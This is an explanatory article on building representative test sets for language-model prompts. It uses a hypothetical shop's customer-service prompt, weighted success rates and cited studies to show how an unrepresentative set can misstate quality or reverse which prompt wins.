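# Representative test examples for language-model prompts

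## How a prompt is tested on examples

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Most people use one through a chatbot, but software companies also build models into other products, such as programs that summarise meetings or answer customers' emails. These programs send text to a model and use its reply. Part of that text is the *prompt*, a set of instructions that a developer writes once. The rest is the *input*, which changes each time.

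Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, interviewed 20 developers who write prompts of this sort. The researchers call them "prompt programs" and define them as prompts that accept variable inputs and run inside an application, where a model interprets them. In their example, a video-meeting service supplies a transcript and an attendee's name, and the model produces a list of that person's tasks and deadlines. The definition excludes one-off requests, such as asking a chatbot about a particular error message. The user reads the answer immediately, and the wording never has to work on another case.

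Developers usually write a prompt with a placeholder that the application fills. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a very simple example in its documentation: an instruction to translate a text from English to Spanish, followed by a placeholder for the text. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) extracted 2,163 such templates from open-source applications and used language models to classify their contents. The classifications were right in a little over 80% of the cases that people checked. About 87% of the templates had a directive, or core instruction. About 40% specified an output format, and 36% added constraints, very often on what to leave out. Half of the templates had a placeholder for a document, a piece of code or other material to work on, and a quarter had one for a user's question.

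### One message through a shop's prompt

Suppose an online shop sells shoes and clothes, and its developer has written a prompt for answering customers' messages. The instructions fill about a page. Customers may return unworn goods within 30 days, but sale items can only be exchanged. Replies should be at most four sentences long and must not promise a refund date. If a message mentions an injury or a lawyer, the model should write only a code that passes the message to a member of staff. The placeholder comes after these instructions.

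A customer writes that the green boots she bought last week pinch, that she has worn them only around the house, and that she would like to return them. The application copies her message into the placeholder and sends the instructions and message together to the model. The model replies in three sentences that she has 30 days, that the boots should be unworn, and that she can print a returns label from her account. The application emails her this reply without anyone at the shop reading it first.

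It isn't clear that the reply is good, because she has worn the boots, though only indoors, and the developer didn't think about indoor wear when writing the rule. Tomorrow there will be other messages the developer didn't expect, such as one in Spanish and one containing only the word "returns", which is one of the awkward inputs in OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*.

### The test loop

The developer cannot read messages that customers have yet to send, so they try the prompt on examples, say, 40 of them. A question about returns might appear in several forms. The sample test cases in Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* include a neatly written "What's your return policy?", the same question with nearly every word misspelt, and a long, rambling message from a customer who suspects that the website is out of date. Some examples come with a correct answer, and others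 with only a note on what a good reply must contain.

A short program then puts each example into the placeholder in turn, calls the model and saves the output. The prompt and the model stay the same throughout.

The developer can then judge the 40 replies in several ways. One is to read them, which is where many teams start. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) describe practitioners' accounts of such informal "vibe checks". Reading works for any reply, including the boots example, but it is slow and must be repeated after every change.

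A fixed check is a few lines of code that pass or fail an output by rule. It suits tasks where only one output is right. In OpenAI's retail example, the model only sorts each customer's question under a label such as "order_status", "return_policy" or "cancel_order", and code can compare that label with the correct one. For the shop's written replies, code can count the sentences or search for a promised refund date, but it cannot check whether the advice about the boots was right.

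The remaining option is to have another model grade the replies. The developer sends this judge the customer's message, the reply and a written standard, and asks for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Anthropic recommends using code where it is sufficient and avoiding human judging if possible because of its cost. A model can make more complex judgments than code can, but Anthropic advises testing its reliability before using it at scale.

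The verdicts are then combined into a score, usually the share of examples that passed. If 34 of the shop's 40 replies pass, the score is 85%. Because one reply may face several checks, the score can instead be the share of individual checks passed. Commey (2026) reports both scores in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*. In one run, a model passed every check on 30% of the examples and passed 51% of the individual checks.

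The developer then looks at the failures. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) recommends starting with around 50 failing cases, writing a short note on what went wrong in each, and then grouping the notes. Perhaps four of the shop's six failures concern sale items. The developer rewrites the prompt's sentence about sale items and runs the prompt again on all 40 examples, because a new sentence can break replies that used to be fine.

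Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, illustrate one round of this loop with a bank's chatbot that should answer only questions about finance. A customer asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the model refuses because the question seems to be about employment. The developer marks the refusal as wrong and explains that questions about credit scores should be answered whatever else is going on in the customer's life. Lee and Kahng's software then generates three similar questions to see whether the fault recurs, proposes a new line for the prompt, reruns the revised prompt on every example collected so far, and shows the old and new replies side by side. The failure also revealed a rule that the original instructions had left unclear, much as the boots did for the shop.

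The loop can run without a person. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, had a model both carry out and rewrite a prompt for grading the urgency of support tickets, using eight tickets with known answers. The first version graded six correctly, and a rewrite graded seven. A later rewrite fell back to six, and the program rejected it. No version graded the remaining ticket correctly, because it was on the boundary between two grades of urgency and the examples didn't make clear enough where one grade ended and the other began.

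### The basic terms

Over the coming year, the shop will receive many messages about late parcels, fewer about returns, and a few from lawyers. This mixture, with each kind of message weighted by how often it occurs, is the *input distribution*. Nobody can inspect all of it because most of the messages have not been sent yet. *Traffic* means the messages that real customers have already sent to the running application. A shop that has not yet started using its prompt has no traffic, though it may have many old emails.

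A *kind of input*, which many papers call a slice, is a group of inputs that share a feature likely to affect the result. Messages about returns are one kind and messages in Spanish are another, so a Spanish message about returns belongs to both.

The *test set* is the collection of examples on which the developer judges the prompt, here the 40 messages. Examples that the developer consults while revising the prompt, or while choosing between versions, form a *development set*, which papers often call a "validation set". The shop's 40 messages became a development set as soon as the developer read the six failures and changed a sentence because of them. A *held-out set* consists of examples that the developer uses for neither purpose. The shop might set aside another 60 messages and run the finished prompt on them at the end. A prompt can come to fit the examples its developer keeps looking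 at, so Commey wants some examples that never guide a revision. Some writers reserve "test set" for the held-out examples.

### What the score decides

Developers most often use these scores to decide whether to keep an edit. Commey took working prompts for several tasks and added a set of general-purpose rules that looked harmless. One small model's score fell from 26 to 9 out of 30 on answering questions from supplied documents with citations, but rose from 4 to 22 out of 30 on extracting data from text into a strict format. A developer who had tried the rules only on data extraction would have kept them, and might have added them to every other prompt in the product. Swings of 17 and 18 cases out of 30 are hard to attribute to chance, but the exact figures may not carry over to larger models, because Commey tested small models on a desktop computer and ran each case once.

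Scores also settle contests between rival prompts, as in Dingler's program, where the version with seven correct tickets won.

The decision with the most at stake is whether to release a prompt. Dingler's example of a well-run prompt keeps its release conditions in the same file as the instructions. On 114 reference tickets, the severity grade must agree with a written standard at least 97% of the time, and the new version must do no worse than the previous one. Commey also recommends running the tests before any change goes live, then sending only 5–10% of traffic to the new version for a day or two. Others are less formal. One practitioner told Lee and Kahng that three developers had held sessions of an hour or two, tried roughly 100 queries between them, and finalized the prompt if the results looked all right.

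### From the examples to the inputs that follow

Each of these decisions is about messages that have not arrived yet, whereas the score is a fact about the examples. The difference is easy to write down. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that the prompt yields a good output for the input $x$. Given a sound judge, the score on $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ estimates

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q(x_i),$$

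while the shop's customers will experience

$$\sum_{x} p(x)\,q(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of future messages that are $x$. The developer chose the examples, and the customers determine $p$. When is the first quantity a good guide to the second?

One developer whom Liang and colleagues interviewed described believing that a prompt was really good, then trying it on fresh inputs and finding it "just terrible". Dingler argues that a developer who adjusts the wording until a handful of visible inputs work has measured only how well the prompt fits those inputs. Anthropic recommends tests that mirror the real distribution of tasks, and OpenAI lists test data that doesn't reproduce the pattern of real traffic as a common mistake. Neither company's guide includes a way to check whether a particular set of examples meets that standard.

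A score can also be wrong because the judge is faulty, regardless of which examples were chosen. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models 600 difficult questions, each with a candidate answer and the correct one, and asked whether the candidate was right. The judges were accurate 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since for 553 of the 600 items the "true" verdict was whatever at least 90% of the judging set-ups had agreed on. A bigger worry is that leniency, defined in the paper as the share of a judge's errors that accept a wrong answer, shifted by as much as 56 percentage points when one judging model was swapped for another. A judge that is equally lenient towards two versions of the shop's prompt may still rank them correctly, but it would make a fixed threshold such as "release at 97%"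 meaningless.

Developers can check for this fault by comparing the judge's verdicts with an expert's on the same outputs. OpenAI advises comparing them separately for good and bad outputs, because a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate when 95% of the outputs are good, even though it misses every failure.

The other source of error is chance, because a model may give different outputs for the same input. The shop's 34 out of 40 could be 33 or 36 on another run, even with nothing changed. Running each example several times and averaging the results reduces this error.

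Neither remedy corrects a poor choice of examples. Suppose the shop had a flawless judge and ran the prompt on each of its 40 messages a thousand times. The developer would then know almost exactly how well the prompt handles those 40 messages, but if all of them were in English, the developer would still not know how well it handles Spanish.

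## What "representative" means, and how it differs from coverage

If the developer added a few Spanish messages to the 40, the test set would be more varied. Whether it would also be more representative depends partly on how many customers write in Spanish and partly on what "representative" means, which is less settled than the guides from Anthropic and OpenAI might suggest.

People have used "representative" in so many ways that Kruskal and Mosteller (1979) catalogued them in *Representative sampling*, drawing on newspapers, scientific papers and statistics texts. Ochsner (2021), in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, summarises the catalogue and notes that confusion about the word grew as the texts became more technical. One use is mere praise, which Kruskal and Mosteller paraphrased as "Take my word, without evidence, that my sample will not lead you astray". Four other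 uses describe something a developer could build.

### Four ways to choose 40 messages

The developer could draw 40 of last month's messages at random, so that nothing about a message affects its chance of selection.

Alternatively, the developer could build a miniature, a set with the same proportions as the shop's real messages. If 60% of messages ask about the status of an order, 30% ask for refunds and 10% are complaints, a set of 40 would contain 24, 12 and 4 of them. Anders Kiaer, the director of Norway's statistical office, proposed this idea to his sceptical colleagues in 1895. Bethlehem (2009) recounts in *The rise of survey sampling* that Kiaer collected about 80,000 forms this way. For example, he chose rural districts so that each local industry had its correct weight. A miniature can match only a few features at once. Ochsner cites a calculation in which eight traits of a person,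 such as sex, marital status and income level, already give 57,600 combinations. The shop's set has only 40 places, but ten topics, four languages, three lengths and two tones would make 240 combinations.

A random sample may not closely match the population. If the shop drew random samples of 40, about 1.5% of them would contain no complaints, and about 4% would contain at least twice the expected number. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe how the statistician Jerzy Neyman addressed this in 1934 by applying the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. Any one sample may be lopsided, but the method's estimates are right on average and come with a margin of error. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, prefers to judge a sample by whether its composition matches the population,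 however the researchers obtained it, because truly random samples are hard to get in practice. Developers usually have the same difficulty before launch, but afterwards every message is on file and they can draw a random sample with one line of code.

Other people use "representative" to mean typical. Bethlehem describes nineteenth-century studies that followed Adolphe Quetelet's idea of the "average man" and looked only at people near the average. The equivalent test set would be 40 clear, polite messages of medium length. It would work for a demonstration, but it leaves out the unusual messages on which a prompt is most likely to fail.

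Finally, "representative" can mean that a set contains at least one message of every kind, in any proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, nickname this sense "Noah's Ark". It is popular in machine learning. Of the 108 papers they examined that introduced datasets at a large conference in 2021, 61% appealed to this kind of coverage and only 14% to matching shares. Ten of the papers called their data representative without justification.

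A test set can have coverage without being representative, or be representative without full coverage. Ten messages of every kind cover all the kinds, but match the traffic only by luck. Forty random messages may match the traffic well but include none from a lawyer. For testing prompts, it is clearest to call a set representative when each kind of input has the same share as in the input distribution and the developer has sampled fairly within each kind. Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds, or of the prompt's requirements, that at least one example tests.

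Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used census data to compare the two properties. They trained two models to predict Californians' incomes, one on a miniature of the population and the other on a sample that deliberately over-represented unusual people. When tested on the state's actual mix of people, the first model did almost as well as one trained on the full data, while the second model's error was 5% higher. But the second model's predictions differed less between White people and Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the data. This experiment concerned training data, where a skewed sample changes the model itself, whereas a skewed test set changes only the prompt's score, which arithmetic can often correct.

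### Quality in use as a weighted average

The previous formula for what customers experience ran over every possible message. Grouping the messages by kind makes it short enough to use. Let $w_k$ be the share of traffic that belongs to kind $k$, and $s_k$ the prompt's success rate on that kind. As long as the kinds don't overlap and together make up all the traffic, quality in use is

$$Q = \sum_k w_k s_k.$$

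Suppose the shop's current instructions, prompt A, succeed on 95% of messages about order status, 80% of refund requests and 30% of complaints.

| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Success rate | Contribution to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 95% | 57 points |
| Refunds | 30% | 80% | 24 points |
| Complaints | 10% | 30% | 3 points |
| All messages | 100% | | 84% |

Suppose the developer tests prompt A on 20 messages of each kind. It passes 19, 16 and 6 of them, which is 41 out of 60, or 68.3%. The judge and the messages are fine, and the figure would be correct for a shop where a third of all messages were complaints.

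Equal numbers of each kind of message make prompt A look worse than it is because it does best on the most common kind. Equal numbers can also make a model look better than it is. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyzes a theoretical case in which a model is least reliable in the widest regions of the space of tasks. Users land in wide regions more often than in narrow ones, so a benchmark that counts each region once reports half the average error (measured as a variance) that users encounter.

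Changing the weights sometimes has little effect on the score. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted public results for 15 models on MMLU, a set of questions in 57 subjects. The best model scored 79.7% with equal weight for every subject, 79.6% with equal weight for every question, and 77.6% with more weight for scientific and technical subjects. The shop's gap is nearly 16 points because prompt A's success rates differ so much across the three kinds.

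### Reweighting, and when it fails

A developer with 20 messages of each kind can correct the overall success rate without rebuilding the test set. Multiplying each kind's measured success rate by its share of traffic and adding the results gives 84%. Weighting individual messages gives the same figure. Each message's weight is its kind's share of traffic divided by that kind's share of the test set, which comes to 1.8 for order status, 0.9 for refunds and 0.3 for complaints. The weighted passes add up to 34.2 + 14.4 + 1.8 = 50.4 out of 60, or 84%.

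Survey statisticians call this post-stratification when they do it after drawing a sample. In Zhao's example, men made up 47.5% of an American mental-health survey sample but 49.1% of the population, so the researchers gave the men's answers slightly more weight. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applies the method to tests of language models. It generates new versions of existing test questions, but this process could fail more often on hard questions and leave too many easy ones, so it groups the questions by difficulty and weights each group back to its original share.

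A developer can also deliberately let test examples stand for unequal numbers of real messages. If the shop has 6,000 messages about orders and 1,000 complaints on file, and the developer draws 20 of each at random, every order message in the test set stands for 300 real ones and every complaint for 50. These weights are the inverse of each message's chance of selection, a rule that de Waal and Scholtus (2023) trace to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The set contains enough complaints to study, and the weighted total still describes the traffic. Bethlehem explains that the chances can be anything, provided that the sampler knows them and none is zero.

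The chance is zero when a kind is missing. If the test set contains no complaints, reweighting the other two kinds gives 90%, which assumes that prompt A does as well on complaints as on everything else. The developer knows only that quality in use lies between 81%, if prompt A fails on every complaint, and 91%, if it fails on none.

Reweighting also fails when the test examples of a kind are unlike the real ones. Suppose the developer invented the 20 complaints and made each one polite and about a single order, whereas real complaints run to several paragraphs and mix up two orders. Prompt A might pass 70% of the invented complaints but 30% of the real ones. The reweighted score would be 88%, and the developer couldn't detect the mistake from the calculation. Dividing complaints into finer kinds helps only if the set includes some realistic messages of each.

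Someone also has to choose the kinds, and survey researchers don't agree on how. Zhao compared three national health surveys. The American one adjusted for seven traits, the German one for four and the Australian one for none. The researchers who adjusted gave very little reasoning for their choices.

### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose one message in 1,000 mentions an injury, and prompt A should pass it to a member of staff. If it missed every such message, quality in use would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. About 96% of random samples of 40 would contain no such message anyway. This doesn't make the definition of "representative" wrong. A success rate counts failures, and the shop also cares what each failure costs. If $c_k$ is the cost of a failure on kind $k$, the expected cost per message is

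$$\sum_k w_k (1 - s_k)\, c_k.$$

If a wrong answer about an order costs £2 in staff time and a missed injury costs £5,000, Prompt A's errors on order status cost 6p per message received, and missing half the injuries costs £2.50 per message received. The developer needs dozens of injury messages to estimate the second figure. A small representative set won't contain that many, so the developer has to collect or write them deliberately.

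Chasalow and Levy write that "data are inherently historical", but a product with no users has no historical data. Its traffic shares are a forecast, so a test set can be representative only of that forecast. The developer can still calculate how much an error in the forecast would matter. If complaints turn out to be 20% of the traffic and order status only 50%, prompt A's quality in use is 77.5% instead of 84%. A shop's old emails are some help in estimating the shares, although people may write differently to an automated service. Coverage is easier to work on before launch because it doesn't require the shares.

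Users may also change their behaviour because the product works badly for them. Suppose customers learn that the automatic replies to complaints are useless, and six in ten of those with a complaint phone the shop instead. Of every 100 messages, 94 remain, and prompt A succeeds on 87% of them. Measured quality in use has risen by three points, even though the prompt is the same and the customers are less happy. A random sample of the new traffic would be representative of it but would not reveal the problem.

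Polls can have the same problem. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* surveyed more than 10 million Americans about the presidential election, received 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alfred Landon would win. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62% of the vote. Zhao notes that the cause is disputed, but one explanation is that the people who replied differed from those who didn't. The developer therefore has to decide whether the test examples should represent the messages that customers send or the ones they would send if the product worked. The shop's logs are not enough for the second, so the developer should also look at the phone records.

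Attackers are harder still because, unlike ordinary customers, they choose their messages according to where the prompt is weak. Someone who wants an undeserved refund will look for wording that gets the model to promise one. That wording may be absent from past traffic and common a week after somebody posts it online, so its past share of traffic is a poor guide, and the developer needs to know whether any such wording exists. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real users' queries and found little resemblance. The paper points out that those collections might still be close to what real attackers send, but its researchers knew of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the matter.

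### Mirroring users or probing for weaknesses

The argument for making a test set mirror users, rather than seek out difficult cases, is that people can interpret the score. If prompt A passes 84% of a large representative set, the shop can expect about 84 good replies to the next 100 messages, and can weigh that against the cost of hiring staff. A set of difficult cases doesn't support this forecast, because its score depends on how hard its author made the cases. It can also waste effort. A developer who spends a week on trick questions that no customer sends may leave unfixed a fault in refunds that affects hundreds of people.

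Probing is useful because ordinary messages are an inefficient way to find faults. Prompt A would fail on about six of 40 random messages: one about order status, two about refunds and three complaints. Forty complaints would produce 28 failures, enough to show patterns. The twenty-fourth message about order status mostly confirms what the other 23 showed. Recent traffic also contains too few inputs that are rare, new or from users who were driven away, and these may do the most harm.

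These aims conflict over which kinds of examples to include and how many of each, but much less over how to word them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to safety tests for applications, recommends that each test question target one risk and still mirror how users naturally write. The shop can include extra injury messages because of the danger involved, and copy their tone and spelling from real emails.

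*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two aims as "in genuine tension" and tries to serve both with one set of questions, which tests how AI models handle the news. The researchers take organic questions from forums and social media and barely edit them, because a set built only from polished expert questions would miss important failures. Experts then write questions to probe slanted framings and edge cases that organic questions rarely reach. Synthetic questions fill the remaining gaps and provide ideological counterparts to existing questions, so that the researchers can compare a model's answers to both. They label every question by policy area, type of task and complexity, with 180 possible combinations.

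About 65% of the questions stay fixed from one round of testing to the next, and the researchers replace the others as the news changes. This figure is unrelated to the share of questions that are organic. The fixed core makes comparisons over time possible. Suppose a model scores 80% on both the core and the other questions in spring. In autumn it again scores 80% on the core but only 70% on the new questions, which happen to be harder. Its total falls to 76.5%, and a developer who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

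This seems a sensible way to cover the subject, but it gives an incomplete estimate of quality in use. The paper doesn't state how much of the set comes from each source or how often real users ask each kind of question, and without those shares nobody can reweight the score. People who post political questions on a forum may also differ from those who ask a chatbot. The paper's validation tests whether experts agree with one another and whether the automated judge agrees with them, but not whether the mixture of questions resembles real use.

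### Two sets with separate scores

It is simpler to keep two test sets and never combine their scores. Suppose prompt A passes 84% of a representative set and 30% of an equally large probing set. The pooled score of 57% is not the expected pass rate for any group of customers. The 84% is a forecast of how often the prompt will succeed in use, and developers can use the probing set to find faults to repair.

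That settles most of the dispute about measurement, but when the two scores disagree, the developer still has to decide which to follow. The decision depends on what each kind of failure costs, which neither test set measures. Suppose an edit raises success on injury messages from 50% to 90% and lowers it on order status from 95% to 94%. Quality in use falls by just over half a point, while the score on the probing set rises. At the costs supposed earlier, the edit saves £2 in missed injuries per message received and adds about a penny in order status failures, so the shop should keep it. If a missed injury cost only £20, the edit would save less than a penny in missed injuries, and the shop should reject it.

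A probing score is also hard to compare over time, because the test writer can always write harder examples. If the score falls from 30% to 20%, the prompt may have got worse or the examples may have got harder. The score is more useful when the shop tests two versions of a prompt on the same examples, or makes some of the examples conditions for release, such as passing every injury message to staff.

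When there is plenty of traffic, a representative set and a coverage set can overlap a good deal. The developer can sample at random within each kind of input to get a success rate for each kind and, after weighting the rates by each kind's share of traffic, an estimate of quality in use. The developer then needs to write or collect extra examples mainly for cases the samples are likely to miss, such as reports of injuries, attacks nobody has tried yet and complaints from customers who now phone instead.

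## When an unrepresentative test set gives the wrong verdict

Developers often care more about whether a prompt beats another one than about how good it is. Suppose the shop's developer has written an alternative to prompt A, called prompt B, that includes a long passage on handling complaints. The developer runs both prompts on the same examples and keeps the one that scores higher. When is this the right decision?

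### From a higher score to a better prompt

Written out for the case where prompt A wins, the reasoning is:

1. Prompt A scores higher than prompt B on the test examples.
2. The examples stand for the inputs to come.
3. The judging is sound.
4. The difference is larger than chance would produce.
5. Therefore prompt A will do better than prompt B in use.

The developer has observed only line 1. Lines 2 to 4 are assumptions, and the conclusion can fail if any of them is false.

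An imperfect judge can still rank two prompts correctly if its error rates are the same for both. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 95% of bad ones. If those rates hold for both the old and the new prompt, a true gain of 2 percentage points appears as a gain of 1.7. But if 65% of the new prompt's outputs are good and the judge accepts only 87% of those, perhaps because of their style, the same true gain appears as a loss of 0.25 points, and adding test examples makes that estimate more precise without correcting it.

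Chance affects the verdict most when several prompts have similar scores. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that repeated tests can rank a group of prompts in nearly the same order but still place different prompts first.

From here on, we assume that the judge is perfect and the test set is large enough that chance doesn't matter. The verdict can still be wrong if the examples are unrepresentative.

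### Two prompts that change places

Prompt B is worse than prompt A on order status, equal on refunds and much better on complaints.

| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Prompt A | Prompt B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 95% | 85% | +10 points |
| Refunds | 30% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Complaints | 10% | 30% | 75% | −45 points |
| Overall, weighted by traffic | | 84% | 82.5% | +1.5 points |
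| Overall, equal numbers of each | | 68.3% | 80% | −11.7 points |

A developer who tests on 20 messages of each kind would find that prompt B does better by a wide margin and switch to it, and the shop's overall success rate would then fall by 1.5 points. This could happen even if every response in the test were graded correctly.

A less lopsided test set than this can also change the winner. A 40-message set that matches the traffic contains 24 messages about order status and 4 complaints, and on average prompt A should pass 0.6 more of the 40 than prompt B. If the developer replaces two of the order-status messages with complaints, prompt B should pass 0.5 more. Prompt B would also become the better prompt in use if complaints rose from 10% to 13% of the traffic and order-status messages fell from 60% to 57%.

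All of this counts every failure equally. Suppose that a wrong reply to a complaint costs the shop ten times as much as any other wrong reply, and call the cost of an ordinary error 1. Prompt A's expected cost per message is

$$0.6(0.05) + 0.3(0.20) + 0.1(0.70)(10) = 0.79,$$

and prompt B's is

$$0.6(0.15) + 0.3(0.20) + 0.1(0.25)(10) = 0.40.$$

Prompt B is now better on the real traffic as well, because its errors cost about half as much in total. It would still be better with a factor well below ten, as long as an error on a complaint costs more than about 1.33 times as much as any other error. A developer who compared only the overall success rates would therefore choose the worse prompt, even with a perfectly representative test set.

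### When the mix can reverse a ranking

Let $d_k$ be prompt A's success rate on kind $k$ minus prompt B's. By the weighted-average formula, A's overall lead is

$$D = \sum_k w_k d_k.$$

The shares $w_k$ are never negative, so if prompt A is at least as good as prompt B on every kind of message, no term in the sum is negative and prompt B cannot come out ahead on any mix. A change of mix can therefore reverse the ranking only if each prompt is better than the other on some kind. When that is true, some mixes favour prompt A and others favour prompt B. For example, a test set of only order-status messages favours prompt A, and one of only complaints favours prompt B.

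The seriousness of errors on each kind of input multiplies $d_k$, just as that kind's share of the traffic does. Treating errors on complaints as ten times as serious has the same effect on the ranking as making complaints 53% of the traffic. A prompt that is at least as good as another on every kind therefore can't lose to it, however serious the errors on each kind are, as long as all errors within a kind are equally serious.

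The rule assumes that both prompts run on the same mix. An older prompt that is five points worse than prompt A on every kind would score 79% on last month's traffic, while prompt A scores 68.3% on equal numbers of each kind. A developer who compared those scores from different test sets would keep the worse prompt.

It also assumes that the test messages of each kind are like the real ones. If the test uses polite complaints the developer invented, prompt A might score higher on every kind of message and still do worse in real use.

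To make a test set with 20 messages of each kind match the mix of real traffic, the developer would have to replace 16 of the 60 messages, or about 27%. Swapping an order-status message for a complaint changes the result most, because A leads by 10 points on order-status messages and trails by 45 on complaints, a difference of 55 points. The wrong mix can therefore shift the overall lead by at most 27% of 55 points, or just under 15. An error of that size could reverse A's true lead of 1.5 points, but not a lead of 20.

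Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a similar result for questions arranged from easiest, at 0, to hardest, at 1:

$$|D_{\text{test}} - D_{\text{use}}| \le L\,W.$$

Here $W$ is the average distance that the test questions would have to move along the scale to match the intended spread of difficulty, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which one system's lead over the other changes with difficulty. If $W$ is 0.1 and $L$ is 0.3, the test misstates the lead by at most 3 points, so any measured lead above 3 points has the right sign. Ten of the 25 public benchmarks the researchers examined had a $W$ of at least 0.1. They measured $W$ against an even spread of difficulty, which they chose as a neutral default and which may not resemble anybody's traffic.

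Real prompts do cross over in this way. When Commey gave a small model fuller system instructions, its score rose from 4 to 30 out of 30 on extracting data but fell from 26 to 16 out of 30 on answering questions from documents. The fuller instructions do better on an equal mix of the two tasks, by 46 to 30 out of 60, but the plain prompt does better when more than about 72% of inputs are document questions. These were two different tasks, and kinds of input within a single task might differ less. Also, 25 of the 60 cases were variants generated from templates, and the plain prompt did badly on extraction mostly because the model wrapped its data in other text, which the strict format didn't allow.

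### Does the skew cancel out?

A developer who only wants to know which of two prompts is better could reasonably object that the test set need not be representative. Both prompts face the same examples, so a set that is too hard lowers both scores, and one that is too easy raises both. The absolute scores would be wrong, but the ranking could still be right.

The objection is right when one prompt's lead is the same on every kind. If a new prompt is five points better on order status, refunds and complaints alike, it is five points better on any mix of them. Skew also doesn't change the winner when it comes only from having too many or too few examples of kinds on which the prompts are equally good. Suppose refund requests, on which prompts A and B tie, make up 60% of the test set instead of 30%, and the other two kinds shrink in proportion. Prompt A's lead falls from 1.5 points to about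 0.9, but A still wins. Too many complaints, however, help prompt B and hurt prompt A.

So the developer only has to match the traffic in the respects that affect one prompt more than the other, but it is difficult to know which those are. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides an example from programming. The researchers built an extension that showed programmers two code suggestions from different models while they worked, and counted the programmer's choice as a vote for the model that wrote it. In three months they collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people on ten models.

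Standard coding tests tend to use one programming language, often Python, and many of their problems resemble competition puzzles. The users wrote in 103 languages, and only 18% of their work resembled such puzzles. When the researchers compared votes on Python with votes on other languages, only 6 of 90 possible win rates between models differed by more than about 17 percentage points. When they compared votes on website and server work with votes on algorithm puzzles, 28 of the 90 differed by that much. Restricting a test set to Python is therefore fairly harmless compared with restricting it to puzzles.

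The models' ranking by votes had almost no correlation with their rankings on three standard coding tests (between −0.15 and 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order). Unrepresentative tests may not explain all of that disagreement, because the votes record which suggestion people preferred, typically after seven seconds, while the tests record whether code works.

*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes at a company, gives the objection more support. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, and the same five models came top in both. It picked the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. But the model in second place on the benchmark was only fifth on the real changes, and the uncertainty interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92. The benchmark separated strong models from weak ones well but was less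 reliable for models that performed similarly, as two versions of a shop's prompt usually will.

### A chatbot for students in Warsaw

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares invented questions with real ones for a chatbot that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships and procedures at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. The study examines the chatbot's search of the faculty's web pages and documents. The chatbot gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer.

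The researchers used Google's Gemini Notebook, on its default settings, to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8. One generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?", whereas students wrote things like "Timetable?". Class schedules were the topic of 27% of the students' questions but only 8.3% of the generated ones. The academic calendar was the topic of 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones, while questions about internships were more than four times as common in the generated set. The generated questions drew on 165 pages or documents, compared with 53 for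 the students' questions. Among the students' questions that had a source, a quarter drew on a single page, the academic calendar.

No single fixed page answered 157 of the students' 322 questions, nearly half, because those questions needed live data or personal details, or were too vague. Every generated question had a source page because the generator had started from one.

The researchers then ran three search set-ups on all 1,851 generated questions and on the 165 student questions that had a source. They measured *Hit@5*, the share of questions for which the right page was among the first five results. Two set-ups search by meaning, and the third also matches keywords.

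| Search set-up | Hit@5, generated questions | Hit@5, students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only, ChromaDB database | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Meaning only, Qdrant database | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Meaning and keywords, Qdrant database | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

A developer with only the generated questions would have expected the search to succeed more than 80% of the time, but it succeeded a little over half the time. The size of the generated set doesn't explain the difference, because the third set-up scored at least 0.824 on every one of 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions.

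Reweighting the generated questions by topic wouldn't have fixed the forecast either, because scores fell in six of the seven largest topics the two sets shared. The generated set had the wrong mix of topics, and its questions about a given topic were also unlike the students' questions about it.

Kucia and Gawlik write that the ranking of set-ups "inverts", since the third came first on the generated questions but behind the second on the students'. That overstates the result, because the gap between 0.545 and 0.527 is only three questions out of 165. Their results do show that keyword matching gained nearly five points on long generated questions and nothing detectable on short real ones. A developer who relied on the generated set would have chosen a search that took eight times as long as the fastest option for no visible benefit. An unrepresentative test set can therefore give the wrong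 verdict even if the ranking doesn't reverse, when the winner's lead disappears on real questions and the winner is slower or more expensive.

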